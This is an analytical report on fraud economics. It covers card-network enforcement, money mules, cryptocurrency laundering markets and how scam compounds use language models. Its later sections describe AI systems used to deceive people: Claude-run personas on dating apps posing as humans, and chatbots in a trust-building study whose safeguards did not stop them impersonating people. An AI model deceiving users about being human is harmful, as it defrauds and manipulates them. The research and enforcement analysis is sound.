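McCoy and colleagues studied what happened when companies whose brands were being copied began complaining to the card networks. Over two years, the researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 sales networks and recorded which merchant account received each payment. Whenever an account was no longer used, they checked where the seller's next payment went.

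| Next successful payment | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, all (48) | Complaint, software (16) | Complaint, medicines (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% | 13% | 9% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% | 50% | 78% |
| None | 18% | 21% | 38% | 13% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. Across all products, they barely raised the share of sellers that stopped taking payments, from 18% to 21%. But among software sellers, the share was 38% after a complaint and 18% without one. The 38% is only six of 16 accounts, but messages from the sellers support the difference. One network told its marketers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user wrote that all the software networks had shut.

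The difference probably came from how persistently companies complained. One large software maker complained about every seller and then about each replacement account, so no bank had reason to take such sellers as clients. Complaints against medicine sellers were less thorough. Two software networks survived by dropping the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for further complaints.

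Sellers that stayed open still lost business. Some asked new customers for identity documents to keep out investigators, and one marketer said only about 10% of orders were now going through. Payment firms that served counterfeiters later built systems to screen out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators, according to McCoy (2016).

Merchant accounts therefore constrained these sellers when enforcement was relentless. Fraud call centres need similar accounts and pay 10% to 17% for processing. McCoy and colleagues report similar fees for high-risk merchants, who may pay 10% or more when an ordinary shop pays under 2%. But fraudsters should lose fewer payments than the counterfeiters did when a bank cuts them off. A shopper who can't pay by card usually gives up, and software sellers had little success with PayPal or bitcoin, whereas a fraud victim has a closer on the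 phone who can explain why the next payment must go to a different account.

### Forged identities and automated recruitment

Thieves could also avoid mules by opening accounts under false names. Florêncio and Herley considered this too slow at scale, because US banks at the time required government identification and a visit to a branch. If each account cleared five transfers before the bank froze it, thieves would need 200 accounts to use 1,000 stolen passwords. AI could make this easier wherever banks open accounts online and check a photographed document against a video of the applicant's face.

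BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals already use deepfakes, or AI-generated likenesses, when opening accounts, and use invented identities to pass the checks. They don't give the number of accounts opened this way or the share of stolen money that passed through them. Both companies profit from concern about the threat, but they also see far more attempted fraud than most outsiders do.

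Their other figures give little evidence of a large increase in new accounts. Reported mule activity rose 16% in 2025, slightly less than authorized losses did. Scam attempts at nine UK institutions rose 62%. If attempts really grew more than three times as fast as losses, something after the first approach was limiting theft. It might have been a lack of receiving accounts, but banks' checks, victims' caution or a shortage of closers would produce the same pattern. The figures also measure different things, and a bank that gets better at spotting mules will report more of them.

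Language models could help recruit mules too, by answering applicants for fake jobs and guiding them through the transfers. This would suit people who don't know they are helping criminals, and 30 of the 112 Dutch mules said they had thought the payments were legitimate. But some of those 30 had trusted an acquaintance in person, and only one gang in 14 recruited strangers by email. Those files end in 2014, and mobile banking has probably since made it easier to use a distant stranger's account, though the stranger can still keep the money.

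More accounts would not necessarily let a gang receive more money. The total it can receive is the number of accounts multiplied by the average amount each one takes in before the bank freezes it. A forged identity gets an account past the bank's first check, but the bank can still notice money arriving from strangers and leaving almost at once. If AI doubled the number of accounts and banks responded by freezing each one after half as many payments, the gang would receive no more than before.

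If the price of ready-to-use accounts fell while fraudsters were buying more of them, that would be good evidence that AI had eased this step. Banks could also publish how many of the mule accounts they close belonged to real people and how many to invented ones.

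## Moving money through cryptocurrency and laundering brokers

Fraudsters who take payment in cryptocurrency don't need a mule to make the payment final, because no bank or network operator can undo a transfer that the owner of the coins approved. A fraudster who talks a victim into sending $100 has the full $100 within minutes and pays no mule a commission. A gang can also create new receiving addresses for free, so it can't run out of them as it can run out of bank accounts.

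The victim first has to buy the cryptocurrency, usually by bank transfer to an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for digital coins. The bank can stop the transfer and the exchange can stop the withdrawal, but a lot of money gets past both. Griffin and Mei, in *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, traced about $5.6 billion a year from five exchanges open to Americans into romance-baiting networks between 2021 and 2023, in payments averaging over $12,000. The networks also sent nearly 99,000 payments of less than $10,000 to exchange accounts each year, often in round sums such as $100 or $500. These look like the small withdrawals that closers allow to build trust. About 78% came from addresses with more than ten transactions, which suggests that the exchanges weren't looking hard for them.

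China tried to close this entrance by banning cryptocurrency trading in late 2021. Griffin and Mei see an apparent fall in Chinese victims after the ban and a shift to American and European ones. The ban may have protected some people in China, but the gangs seem to have replaced them with victims elsewhere, much as advertisers moved scam ads out of Taiwan.

Anyone can follow the coins after they move, because the network keeps a public record of every transfer. Fraudsters prefer stablecoins, which their issuers keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The most popular is Tether, also called USDT, which made up 78% of the volume at the addresses that Griffin and Mei linked to the networks. Tether's issuer can block any address, so a single company can freeze most of the money. The *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025) from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia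 describes how investigators traced, froze and seized about $225 million in Tether connected with thefts from over 430 suspected victims.

Fraudsters also have to convert much of their cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because few landlords or officials accept it, though some of their suppliers do. Vendors on Xinbi Guarantee, a large criminal marketplace, sell stolen personal data, deepfake software and laundering services, and all payments are in Tether, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). A gang can pay these vendors without cashing out.

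### A market for laundering

A gang that doesn't want to launder its own money can hire a broker. Some brokers recruit people who rent out their bank or exchange accounts, while others deal in cash or sell stolen coins at a discount to buyers willing to take the risk, according to a 2026 report chapter by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, reprinted in Asia Times. Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British defence and security institute, told Chainalysis that the networks grew out of China's limits on taking money abroad. Wealthy people evading the limits supply a pool of money, and brokers match it with criminals' proceeds. If that is right, the brokers' capacity depends partly on how many people want to move savings out of China.

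Hiring a launderer means handing stolen money to a criminal who may keep it. Guarantee marketplaces, most of them groups of channels on the messaging app Telegram, address this risk by holding a buyer's payment until the vendor has done the work and by requiring vendors to put down a deposit. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) follows one vendor that claimed a deposit of about $209,000, although most vendors put down between a few hundred and a thousand dollars. Buyers can also check ratings and reviews. A gang that knows no trusted launderer can therefore hire a stranger, which eases the trust problem that usually slows a criminal business.

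The largest of these marketplaces was Huione Guarantee, part of the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group. It had received more than $31 billion in cryptocurrency by the time it closed, according to Elliptic, another blockchain analysis company. That sum covers everything on sale there, including stolen data and websites, so it overstates the amount laundered.

### How much money moves

Estimates of laundering volumes differ enormously, mostly because they count different things.

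Griffin and Mei started with addresses where fraudsters had told victims to send money, including 4,512 on the Ethereum network, which received most of the money. They traced the money from the Ethereum addresses to accounts at exchanges and kept the accounts that received more than $100,000, reasoning that fraudsters rarely send a victim that much. They then added other accounts that probably had the same owners. Their estimate was $27.8 billion a year, with a range of $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion under stricter or looser tracing rules. The total may include money from the same criminals' other business.

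The widely quoted $75 billion comes from an earlier version of the paper. *More on Pig Butchering* (2024), a blog post, points out that this figure measures deposits into suspicious accounts and counts some money twice, for example when a network moved funds from one exchange to another. Press reports had treated it as money stolen from victims.

Chainalysis identifies the wallets of particular services and adds up what they receive, so it misses wallets that nobody has identified. Its 2023 estimate for all cryptocurrency scams was $4.6 billion, a sixth of Griffin and Mei's yearly average for one kind of scam. When AML Intelligence (2026) covered the company's latest estimates, a spokesperson declined to detail the method. TRM Labs, a rival firm, gives a figure for Chinese laundering networks that is more than six times Chainalysis's, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National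 Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*.

The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, counts only money it can tie to crime. According to TRM Labs, FinCEN found that Huione Group laundered over $4 billion and attributed at least $36 million of it to romance and investment scams.

| Estimate by | Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin and Mei | $27.8 billion a year | 2021–2023 | Deposits at exchanges by romance-baiting networks |
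| Chainalysis | $16.1 billion | 2025 | Payments into Chinese-language laundering services |
| TRM Labs | Over $100 billion | 2026 report | Money processed by Chinese laundering networks |
| Elliptic | At least $103 billion | Lifetime | All payments into Huione Pay, the group's payment arm |
| FinCEN | Over $4 billion | August 2021 to January 2025 | Criminal proceeds laundered by Huione Group |

The $5.6 billion a year from Western exchanges is probably the best guide to what Western victims lose by this route. The Justice Department cites a similar figure, $7.2 billion in cryptocurrency investment fraud that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025, although the two figures cover different years and countries.

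Growth in laundering is better evidence of launderers' capacity than these totals, which don't measure how much more money they could have handled. Chainalysis estimates that all known laundering on blockchains grew from $10 billion in 2020 to over $82 billion in 2025, or about 52% a year. Some of that growth comes from Chainalysis getting better at identifying wallets. But if most of it is real, launderers could absorb a doubling of business in two or three years.

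### What launderers charge

Moving coins between addresses is cheap. Griffin and Mei estimate that networks spent 0.33% of the money on transaction costs, including the extra swaps that make it harder to trace. On a $70,000 loss, the average in the Jinbei scheme, that is $231. (Their February 2024 draft put the cost at 0.87%.) For comparison, they cite older estimates of 4% to 20% for laundering commissions and 7% to 16% for carrying euro notes to Colombia.

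The comparison makes cryptocurrency look cheaper than it is, because the 0.33% leaves out the cost of getting money into and out of exchanges. The discount on coins openly sold as stolen is a better guide to the full cost. Chainalysis reports that buyers sometimes pay 10% to 20% less than the normal rate for them. That discount is about what launderers charged in the older estimates, so cryptocurrency may have made moving money much cheaper without doing the same for cashing it out.

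A discount this large could mean that launderers are scarce, but it could also compensate buyers for risk. A buyer who pays $85 for $100 of stolen coins breaks even if 15% of such purchases end up frozen. The average risk looks far lower, since the $225 million seizure, one of the larger ones, equals 0.8% of a single year's flow in Griffin and Mei's estimate. But these sellers also handle coins from hacks, which investigators watch closely, and a buyer may go to prison as well as lose the money. It isn't possible to say how much of the discount remains after compensating buyers for these risks.

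A widening discount would be better evidence of a shortage, but Chainalysis gives only one range, with no separate figures for before and after any marketplace closed.

Other evidence suggests that laundering services, at least automated ones, have spare capacity. The vendor in Recorded Future's report complained of intense competition, which would be unlikely if customers were queuing for launderers. Sellers of discounted coins cleared their largest transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes in late 2025. As a group, they handled their first $1 billion within 236 days of their first known payment, while money mule networks took 1,277 days.

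Mule networks move money more slowly, which suggests that they do face shortages, because they need people to act in real time with their own accounts. One vendor warned that same-day jobs depended on whether mules or staff were available, and charged about $4,220 extra for long trips. A gang that needs cash in a particular city today may well have to wait or pay more.

Even a 20% laundering fee would leave a gang $56,000 of a victim's $70,000 loss, so the fee alone wouldn't stop the gang from taking on more victims.

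### What happened when marketplaces closed

Telegram shut down Huione Guarantee in May 2025, the same month FinCEN (2025) proposed cutting Huione Group off from the US financial system. Vendors quickly moved elsewhere, and Chainalysis found that they carried on without interruption. Huione had bought 30% of a smaller marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). Security Affairs' *Telegram-based illicit billionaire marketplace Tudou Guarantee stopped transactions* reports that Tudou's user numbers soon doubled.

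Xinbi also gained business. TRM Labs estimates that its daily receipts nearly doubled between May and December 2025, according to *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee* (Muncaster, 2026). This shows that many buyers and sellers found each other again within months, but it doesn't prove that total trade held up, because the other marketplaces were declining over the same period.

In January 2026 Tudou stopped trading in its public groups. Flare's *The Tudou Succession* found three rival platforms each claiming to have acquired it, while much of its trade went to Xinbi. Tom Robinson of Elliptic told The Hacker News that about as many marketplaces were operating as before.

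These closures are a weaker test of laundering capacity than they appear. A marketplace introduces buyers to vendors and holds deposits, but the vendors own the wallets and recruit the mules, so closing Huione Guarantee left nearly all of the capacity intact. The vendor that Recorded Future followed stopped trading on one marketplace in April 2026 and was on Xinbi by about May. Gangs can evidently replace a marketplace easily, but replacing the launderers might be much harder.

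Chinese prosecutors charged 3,032 people over cryptocurrency laundering in 2024, according to AML Intelligence, and Chinese-language laundering networks still handled $16.1 billion the next year. But the total might have been higher without the prosecutions, and many of those charged may have been mules, whom the networks expect to lose.

In October 2025, the United States indicted Chen Zhi, the chairman of the fraud company Prince Group, and sought to confiscate bitcoin that prosecutors say he controlled. It also joined the United Kingdom in imposing sanctions on the group. The bitcoin was past profit. Losing it hurts the owner badly and may frighten others who keep their savings in bitcoin, but it doesn't reduce how many payments brokers can process.

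FinCEN finalized its rule against Huione Group in the same month, and Cambodia was already raiding compounds, so nobody could credit a fall in fraud to any one of these measures. The FBI's count of cybercrime losses rose by 26% in 2025, which rules out a collapse that year. The measures could still have had a modest effect, because the count covers only about seven months after Huione Guarantee closed and less than three after the Prince Group action, and it includes some losses from frauds that began earlier.

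Huione's payment business tried to adapt as well. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed extending its rule to another Cambodian company, H-Pay, and to any other successor, so that Huione could not get around the ban. The Justice Department seized a cloud computing account that Huione subsidiaries used.

In September 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned Xinbi, a court authorized the seizure of its Telegram channels, and investigators seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets with help from Tether's issuer. The Treasury says Xinbi has processed over $24 billion since about 2022, or roughly $15 million a day. At that rate, the seized money equaled three or four days' trade. TRM Labs puts the total processed at more than $36 billion. Xinbi's customers included companies linked to Prince Group, according to IANS's *US sanctions Chinese-language scam hub* (2026).

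Xinbi's administrators complained to users about the freeze and announced a move to a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson expects them to try to rebuild but thinks the sanctions will make it very difficult. This is a better test than the earlier closures of whether enforcement can cause a shortage of laundering services, because the authorities took vendors' money as well as attacking the marketplace, and Xinbi was the obvious place for vendors to go. A wider discount on stolen coins over the next year, or a shift by gangs to slower routes, would be the first good evidence of a real shortage.

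### Where cash-out still binds

Cash-out probably isn't the current bottleneck for romance-baiting paid in cryptocurrency. Launderers compete for customers, their known business has grown about eightfold in five years, and the loss of the largest marketplace caused no visible backlog. If software let these gangs persuade twice as many victims, brokers would probably launder the extra money, perhaps charging more for the first year or so.

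Moving money is harder for fraud that runs on cards and bank accounts. The vendor in Recorded Future's report, which works mainly with stolen card details, was constantly looking for partners who could give it payment channels and said it couldn't trust its previous card suppliers. Small-time fraudsters seem to struggle with cashing out too, since threads about it draw the most replies on one fraud forum. Call centres that take card payments still pay heavily for processing and worry about losing it. They can ask victims to pay in cryptocurrency, but then a closer has to talk a nervous retiree through opening an exchange account, which leaves less time for other victims.

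The authorities could still make cash-out a bottleneck for romance-baiting, because so much of the money passes through a few companies. Griffin and Mei found that it left the network mainly through three large exchanges, Binance, Huobi and OKX. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to disregarding anti-money-laundering laws, but the flows continued to the end of 2024. Since then, romance-baiting gangs have sent a shrinking share of their money to exchanges, possibly because exchanges can freeze it, and over 10% now goes through the Chinese-language brokers. If exchanges became stricter, more money would move to those brokers, who would then need many more mules and much more cash than they have needed so far.

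## Where fraudsters use language models now

Fraudsters use language models mostly to write and translate messages, and there is little sign that they use them to move money. In the compounds, a worker still reads the victim's messages and sends the replies. Software that talks to victims on its own has appeared mainly in frauds that take less from each victim, where a clumsy reply might lose the fraudster hundreds of dollars instead of tens of thousands.

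### ChatGPT at the chat worker's desk

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers copied text by hand between ChatGPT and the app they used to talk to the victim. They used ChatGPT to rewrite rough drafts in a chosen style, such as that of an "upper-class professional", to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Portuguese and Italian, and to draft replies to victims' messages. At least 75% of the interviewees reported face-swapping on short video calls.

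These uses make a worker more convincing or let the worker write to people in more countries, but the company still needs the worker. Fewer than 35% of the insiders (at most 11) described experiments that could save more labour. Some companies used a model to generate many versions of the opening message, and others had one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody described a company that had automated the whole trust-building stage, although Gressel and colleagues saw its early part become more automated over the year.

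All 34 insiders used ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of how much it helped, because there were no non-users to compare them with. ChatGPT costs very little compared with what one victim can lose, so managers would adopt it for even a small improvement. The choice of software was also partly company policy, since managers feared government surveillance and gave strict instructions to avoid Chinese models. The interviews describe the models of 2024 and 2025, which were much weaker than those available now.

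OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has seen some of the same work in its users' accounts. Its *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes workers, apparently in Cambodia, who used ChatGPT to write comments under strangers' social media posts, often about golf. Their usual targets were men over 40, many of them in medical jobs. More often, the workers used ChatGPT to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. Many of these attempts failed. Some targets called the conversation a scam or told the worker to leave them alone, and some of the comments got no response.

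Translation also lets scam compounds target speakers of languages for which they would struggle to hire staff. The Cambodian group described in OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) sent fake job offers in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. It probably would not have tried Kinyarwanda if it had needed to find fluent writers.

By October 2025 OpenAI had also banned fraud networks that probably operated from Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concludes that most of them were "fitting AI into existing scam playbooks". Even so, one Cambodian group found a way to save labour. It invited targets to a WhatsApp group in which half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their trades. The fraudsters had written the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it in a single block, so one worker could have played every part.

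### Software for supervisors

Some companies sell software that puts these functions on the worker's screen. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined the code, marketing and ownership of two sets of these tools, which people working in compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines had said they used. C4ADS, a nonprofit that researches conflict and security, carried out the investigation with the Associated Press.

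One program connects to 14 social media and messaging platforms and translates chats in more than 100 languages. It includes a chatbot that helps a worker pose as a member of a technical profession and stores the details the worker gives it. The program can also translate stored conversations into Chinese, so a Chinese-speaking manager can check what a worker has written to a victim in Spanish. Without this translation, a company that recruits from dozens of countries would need supervisors who speak the victims' languages.

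The other set, 007TG, had 13 products and has since closed. One product put 15 platforms on a single screen, generated automatic replies and let workers pass leads to one another. According to a job advert for an engineer to build it, the product would also show whether a colleague had already talked to the same person. Another product took screenshots of employees' desktops at random, recorded their hours and used AI to write reports on their behaviour.

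Supervision may be one of the first labor costs that AI reduces in a scam compound. The vendor of the 007TG messaging product claimed that it tracked changes in the emotional tone of targets' replies. If that works even roughly, one team leader could watch more workers, and the company would spend less on supervisors while keeping its chat staff.

These features may not work, and the investigation couldn't measure how often anyone used them. Much of what Di Girolamo reports comes from the sellers' advertising, and the translation program's websites carry testimonials from users who are probably fake. The sellers also presented their products as tools for Chinese businesses expanding abroad, so some customers may have been legitimate.

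007TG announced in December 2025 that hackers had compromised its servers and that it was shutting down. Nobody has reported whether the compounds that used it lost any business. They may have switched easily to a rival product. The monitoring product could connect to more than 20 models and model providers, which suggests that its makers expected customers to change models to suit the task or after losing access to one.

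Fraud companies also use ordinary chatbots for office work. OpenAI found a centre, very probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to organize schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city, that used ChatGPT to record workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. The network also used it to write and translate messages for investment, romance and gambling frauds, and to generate images of forged passports and legal notices.

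The Poipet network also used ChatGPT to make adverts for "chatter" jobs that included flights, meals and accommodation. It would have had little reason to fly people in if its software could handle the chats alone. This suggests that the network still wanted more chat workers even though it used AI in many parts of its business. However, this is only one network, and some of the adverts may have been a way to lure people for ransom.

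### Where software holds the conversation

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian operation, which bought social media adverts for a fake dating agency and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman he was looking for and sent him on to Telegram. There, workers and automated messages kept him talking. Once he seemed to trust the agency, a human "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write messages pressing him to pay for a series of tasks.

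The operation divided the work much as a romance-baiting compound does, with a handover before the larger payments, but software handled much of the early conversation. The sums were much smaller. OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, and the workers' messages suggest that it took thousands of dollars a day. If it defrauded 300 people a month and took $5,000 a day, the average victim lost about $500, less than 1% of the average loss in the Jinbei scheme. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim, or roughly $1,200 (OpenAI's caption gives $12,000, which looks like a mistake).

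OpenAI couldn't verify how much money the operation made. It also thought targeted advertising was a key driver of engagement, so the operation may have succeeded more because it reached suitable men than because of its chatbot.

The largest known case of automated chat involves dating apps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 of them and told users that everyone on them was human. About three quarters of the profiles were invented people operated by Claude, Anthropic's language model. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users.

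That is around 169,000 messages a day. A person sending one every 30 seconds for a 12-hour shift would send 1,440, so the studio would have needed more than 100 people typing without a break to send that many.

The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid per message, video call and social media follow. They did what the model could not, mainly live video calls, to convince users that the app was genuine. Their chat was also partly automated. A smaller model offered them three possible replies, and they tapped one. If the proportion in the users' feed held for the whole pool, the studio was using roughly 1,600 real people. Conversation now cost the studio very little, but it still needed many people to appear on video. Cambodian fraud companies seem to need them too, since they advertise for "models" to appear on video calls.

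This case shows that a model can keep thousands of people talking, but it is much weaker evidence about investment fraud. The studio made its money from the conversations, since users had a limited number of messages and bought in-app coins to send more. It didn't have to persuade anyone to move their savings, so it needed no closers and no bank accounts that could take in $70,000 from a stranger. Each user also had less to lose and so less reason to be careful.

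Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and that they are not typical misuse, so published cases probably make automation look more common than it is. But the cases are also biased in the other direction, because developers can ban only what they notice. A worker who asks ChatGPT to translate a demand for a fake withdrawal fee is easier to notice than a persona chatting about dinner. In the dating-app case, the studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made its money. Developers also can't see fraudsters who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Trust-building could therefore be more automated than these reports suggest, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can say by how much.

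Potential victims also use language models to protect themselves. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as fraudsters use it to carry them out. The estimate depends on how much fraudulent use OpenAI detects, and the two uses aren't equivalent, because a fraudster can send one generated message to thousands of people while checking a suspicious message protects only one.

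Discussions among criminals also suggest that automated conversation has spread furthest in low-value schemes. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from a period of more than 15 years. They found that generative AI had mainly affected activities that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search engine results and running social media bots, along with some romance scams. It had done little to help unskilled newcomers, who got more use out of ready-made scripts.

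It makes sense for automation to start in such schemes because they already run on software, so adding a language model takes little reorganization. Each conversation is also worth so little that paying a person to hold it is hardly justified. In romance-baiting, where one strange reply could waste weeks of work, a company has more reason to keep a person monitoring the conversation.

Hughes and colleagues left out serious organized crime groups, but forum users and compound insiders both mostly use mainstream products rather than special criminal models. Hughes and colleagues also see encouraging signs that the safeguards on mainstream models are limiting new kinds of harm. Those safeguards do less to stop translation and polite conversation, which look harmless.

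### Hardly any talk of AI where the money moves

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked for mentions of AI at each stage of fraud, including cash-out. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, an English-language dark-web forum. They sorted the communities into six stages and searched for 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

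| Stage in the study | Main subject | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share | Median comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% | 3 |
| Acquisition | Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% | 3 |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% | 3 |
| Identity | False documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% | 2 |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% | 2 |
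| Extraction | Laundering and cash-out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% | 4 |

AI came up about 25 times as often in the hacking community as in the cash-out community. But hackers write code, which is one of the main uses of language models everywhere, so the communities about fraud methods are a fairer comparison. If people had mentioned AI as often in the banking and cash-out communities as in the fraud-methods communities, the researchers would have found about 30 mentions instead of eight. This roughly fourfold gap is smaller but still clear.

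Mentions are also an imperfect measure of use, since someone can bring up ChatGPT to mock it, and someone who uses it every day may never mention it. The search terms didn't include the word "AI" on its own, so the researchers will have missed some discussion. In the hacking community, posts about AI drew no more replies than other posts, which Sundriyal and colleagues take as a sign that members now treat AI as routine.

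None of the six stages covers the long conversation with a victim, either. "Execution" here means a community that discusses banks and their security checks. The 0.05% therefore doesn't measure how much fraudsters use AI when they talk to victims, and the insiders' accounts are far better evidence of that. The Dread figures are more useful for the steps after the conversation, where they suggest language models have changed very little so far.

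Cash-out posts also drew more replies than posts about any other stage. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that each case may need its own advice, that people may take more care because mistakes are expensive, or that a small community may be friendlier about replying. The first two explanations would fit with fraudsters finding cash-out difficult. But most Dread users don't launder money for compounds, so the replies are better evidence of the trouble that small card fraudsters have in getting paid.

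### What victims told the FBI

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. The bureau received 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. For all cyber-enabled fraud, HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about 453,000 complaints and more than $17.7 billion in losses. AI-related fraud made up about 5% of both complaints and losses. Its share of investment fraud losses was higher, at about 7% ($632 million of $8.6 billion), according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

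If the compounds the 34 insiders described are at all typical, criminals must have used AI in far more than 5% of frauds. A victim may recognize a fake video of a celebrity but has no way of knowing that ChatGPT polished a stranger's messages. The FBI says its figures may be too low.

The same figures could overstate the harm that AI caused. PPC Land describes them as covering schemes "referencing AI", which could include fake AI trading programs run by fraudsters who used no AI themselves. Where fraudsters did use AI, many victims might have lost the same money without it, to a worker using a script and a dictionary.

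The average loss was about $39,900 per AI-related complaint and $39,100 per fraud complaint overall, which is no sign that AI lets fraudsters take more from each victim. Even if AI made no difference, the AI-related average should have been noticeably higher, because investment fraud, where losses tend to be large, made up 71% of AI-related losses but only 49% of all fraud losses. This comparison can't rule out an effect, though, because fraudsters probably also used AI on many of the people whose complaints don't mention it.

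## Can a model replace the worker who chats, and at what cost

A language model can probably do most of a chat worker's typing, and the cheapest models now cost far less than even a captive worker. It is less certain that a model would do the job as well. Researchers cannot ethically test whether software can talk strangers out of their savings, so they have instead measured trust, clicks on deceptive links and willingness to install an app.

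### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues came closest to testing the chat worker's job. They asked 22 volunteers to text with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a program built on two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but the volunteers thought both were people. The partners followed similar plans drawn from scam playbooks and victims' chats. They began with small talk, moved on to personal confidences, and on the last day asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The models' safeguards did not stop them from posing as people.

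Afterwards the volunteers reported trusting the program more overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about seven times in 1,000 if people trusted both partners equally). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and less clear for reliability, such as expecting the partner to keep a promise (p = 0.076). The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the program, and one called its company "almost addictive".

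The program also persuaded more volunteers to install an app: 46% (ten people), against 18% (four people) for the human partners. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but don't report a test of it. If the ten and the four came from separate groups of 22, an exact test would give p of about 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Every volunteer was paired with both the person and the program, so the right test counts only those who installed one partner's app and not the other's. If the four who installed the person's app also installed the program's, then six installed only the program's app, none installed only the person's, and p is 0.03. If no one installed both, ten installed only the program's app, four installed only the person's, and p is 0.18. Without knowing how many installed both, we can't tell whether the result is significant.

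The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app. The program recommended a productivity app, having said two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve it. Some people may have installed that app as a favour, and might have done the same for a human partner with the same story. The volunteers also knew that both partners belonged to the study team, which is a good reason to trust an app from either of them, and nobody asked them for money.

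Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew for lack of time or interest. Those who stayed had agreed to chat every day, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a program keeps the attention of a stranger who hasn't agreed to chat. That matters a lot in fraud because most conversations end early.

The human partners were university employees with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues expect that real fraudsters, who have months of practice, would do better. That is plausible, but many workers in compounds are exhausted, write in a foreign language and handle dozens of chats at once. The volunteers mostly praised the program for its attention, which an overworked captive would probably find harder to match than a university employee would.

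Gressel and colleagues conclude that models "may match humans in building emotional trust", and a study of 22 people can't support much more than that. *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, a 2026 paper on AI and fraud, overstates their results by citing them as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators. However, the models used in the study are now old, and current ones would probably do at least as well.

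### From trust to clicks and money

Greater trust doesn't automatically lead people to give more money. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody.

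Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and differences this small could easily be chance. Neither kind of adviser was told to push for a donation, and participants knew when they were talking to AI. A model trying to get money might well have done better. Still, the result suggests that a company can't assume more trusting victims will pay more.

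Phishing trials come closer to measuring compliance, because they record whether people click a link in a deceptive email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial with personalized messages, which sent emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. Software looked up each target on the web and wrote a personal email, and 10% of recipients clicked. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. A senior security researcher also wrote to 100 of the staff using the same kind of public information, and 24% of them clicked.

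The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or about 29 minutes per click. The software cost about 3 cents per email, or 30 cents per click. At those rates, the person would be cheaper only if skilled work cost less than about 62 cents an hour. A gang with a short list of rich targets would still prefer the person, who got more than twice as many clicks from the same number of people. The models were small and ran on the researchers' own hardware, so better models might close some of that gap in clicks.

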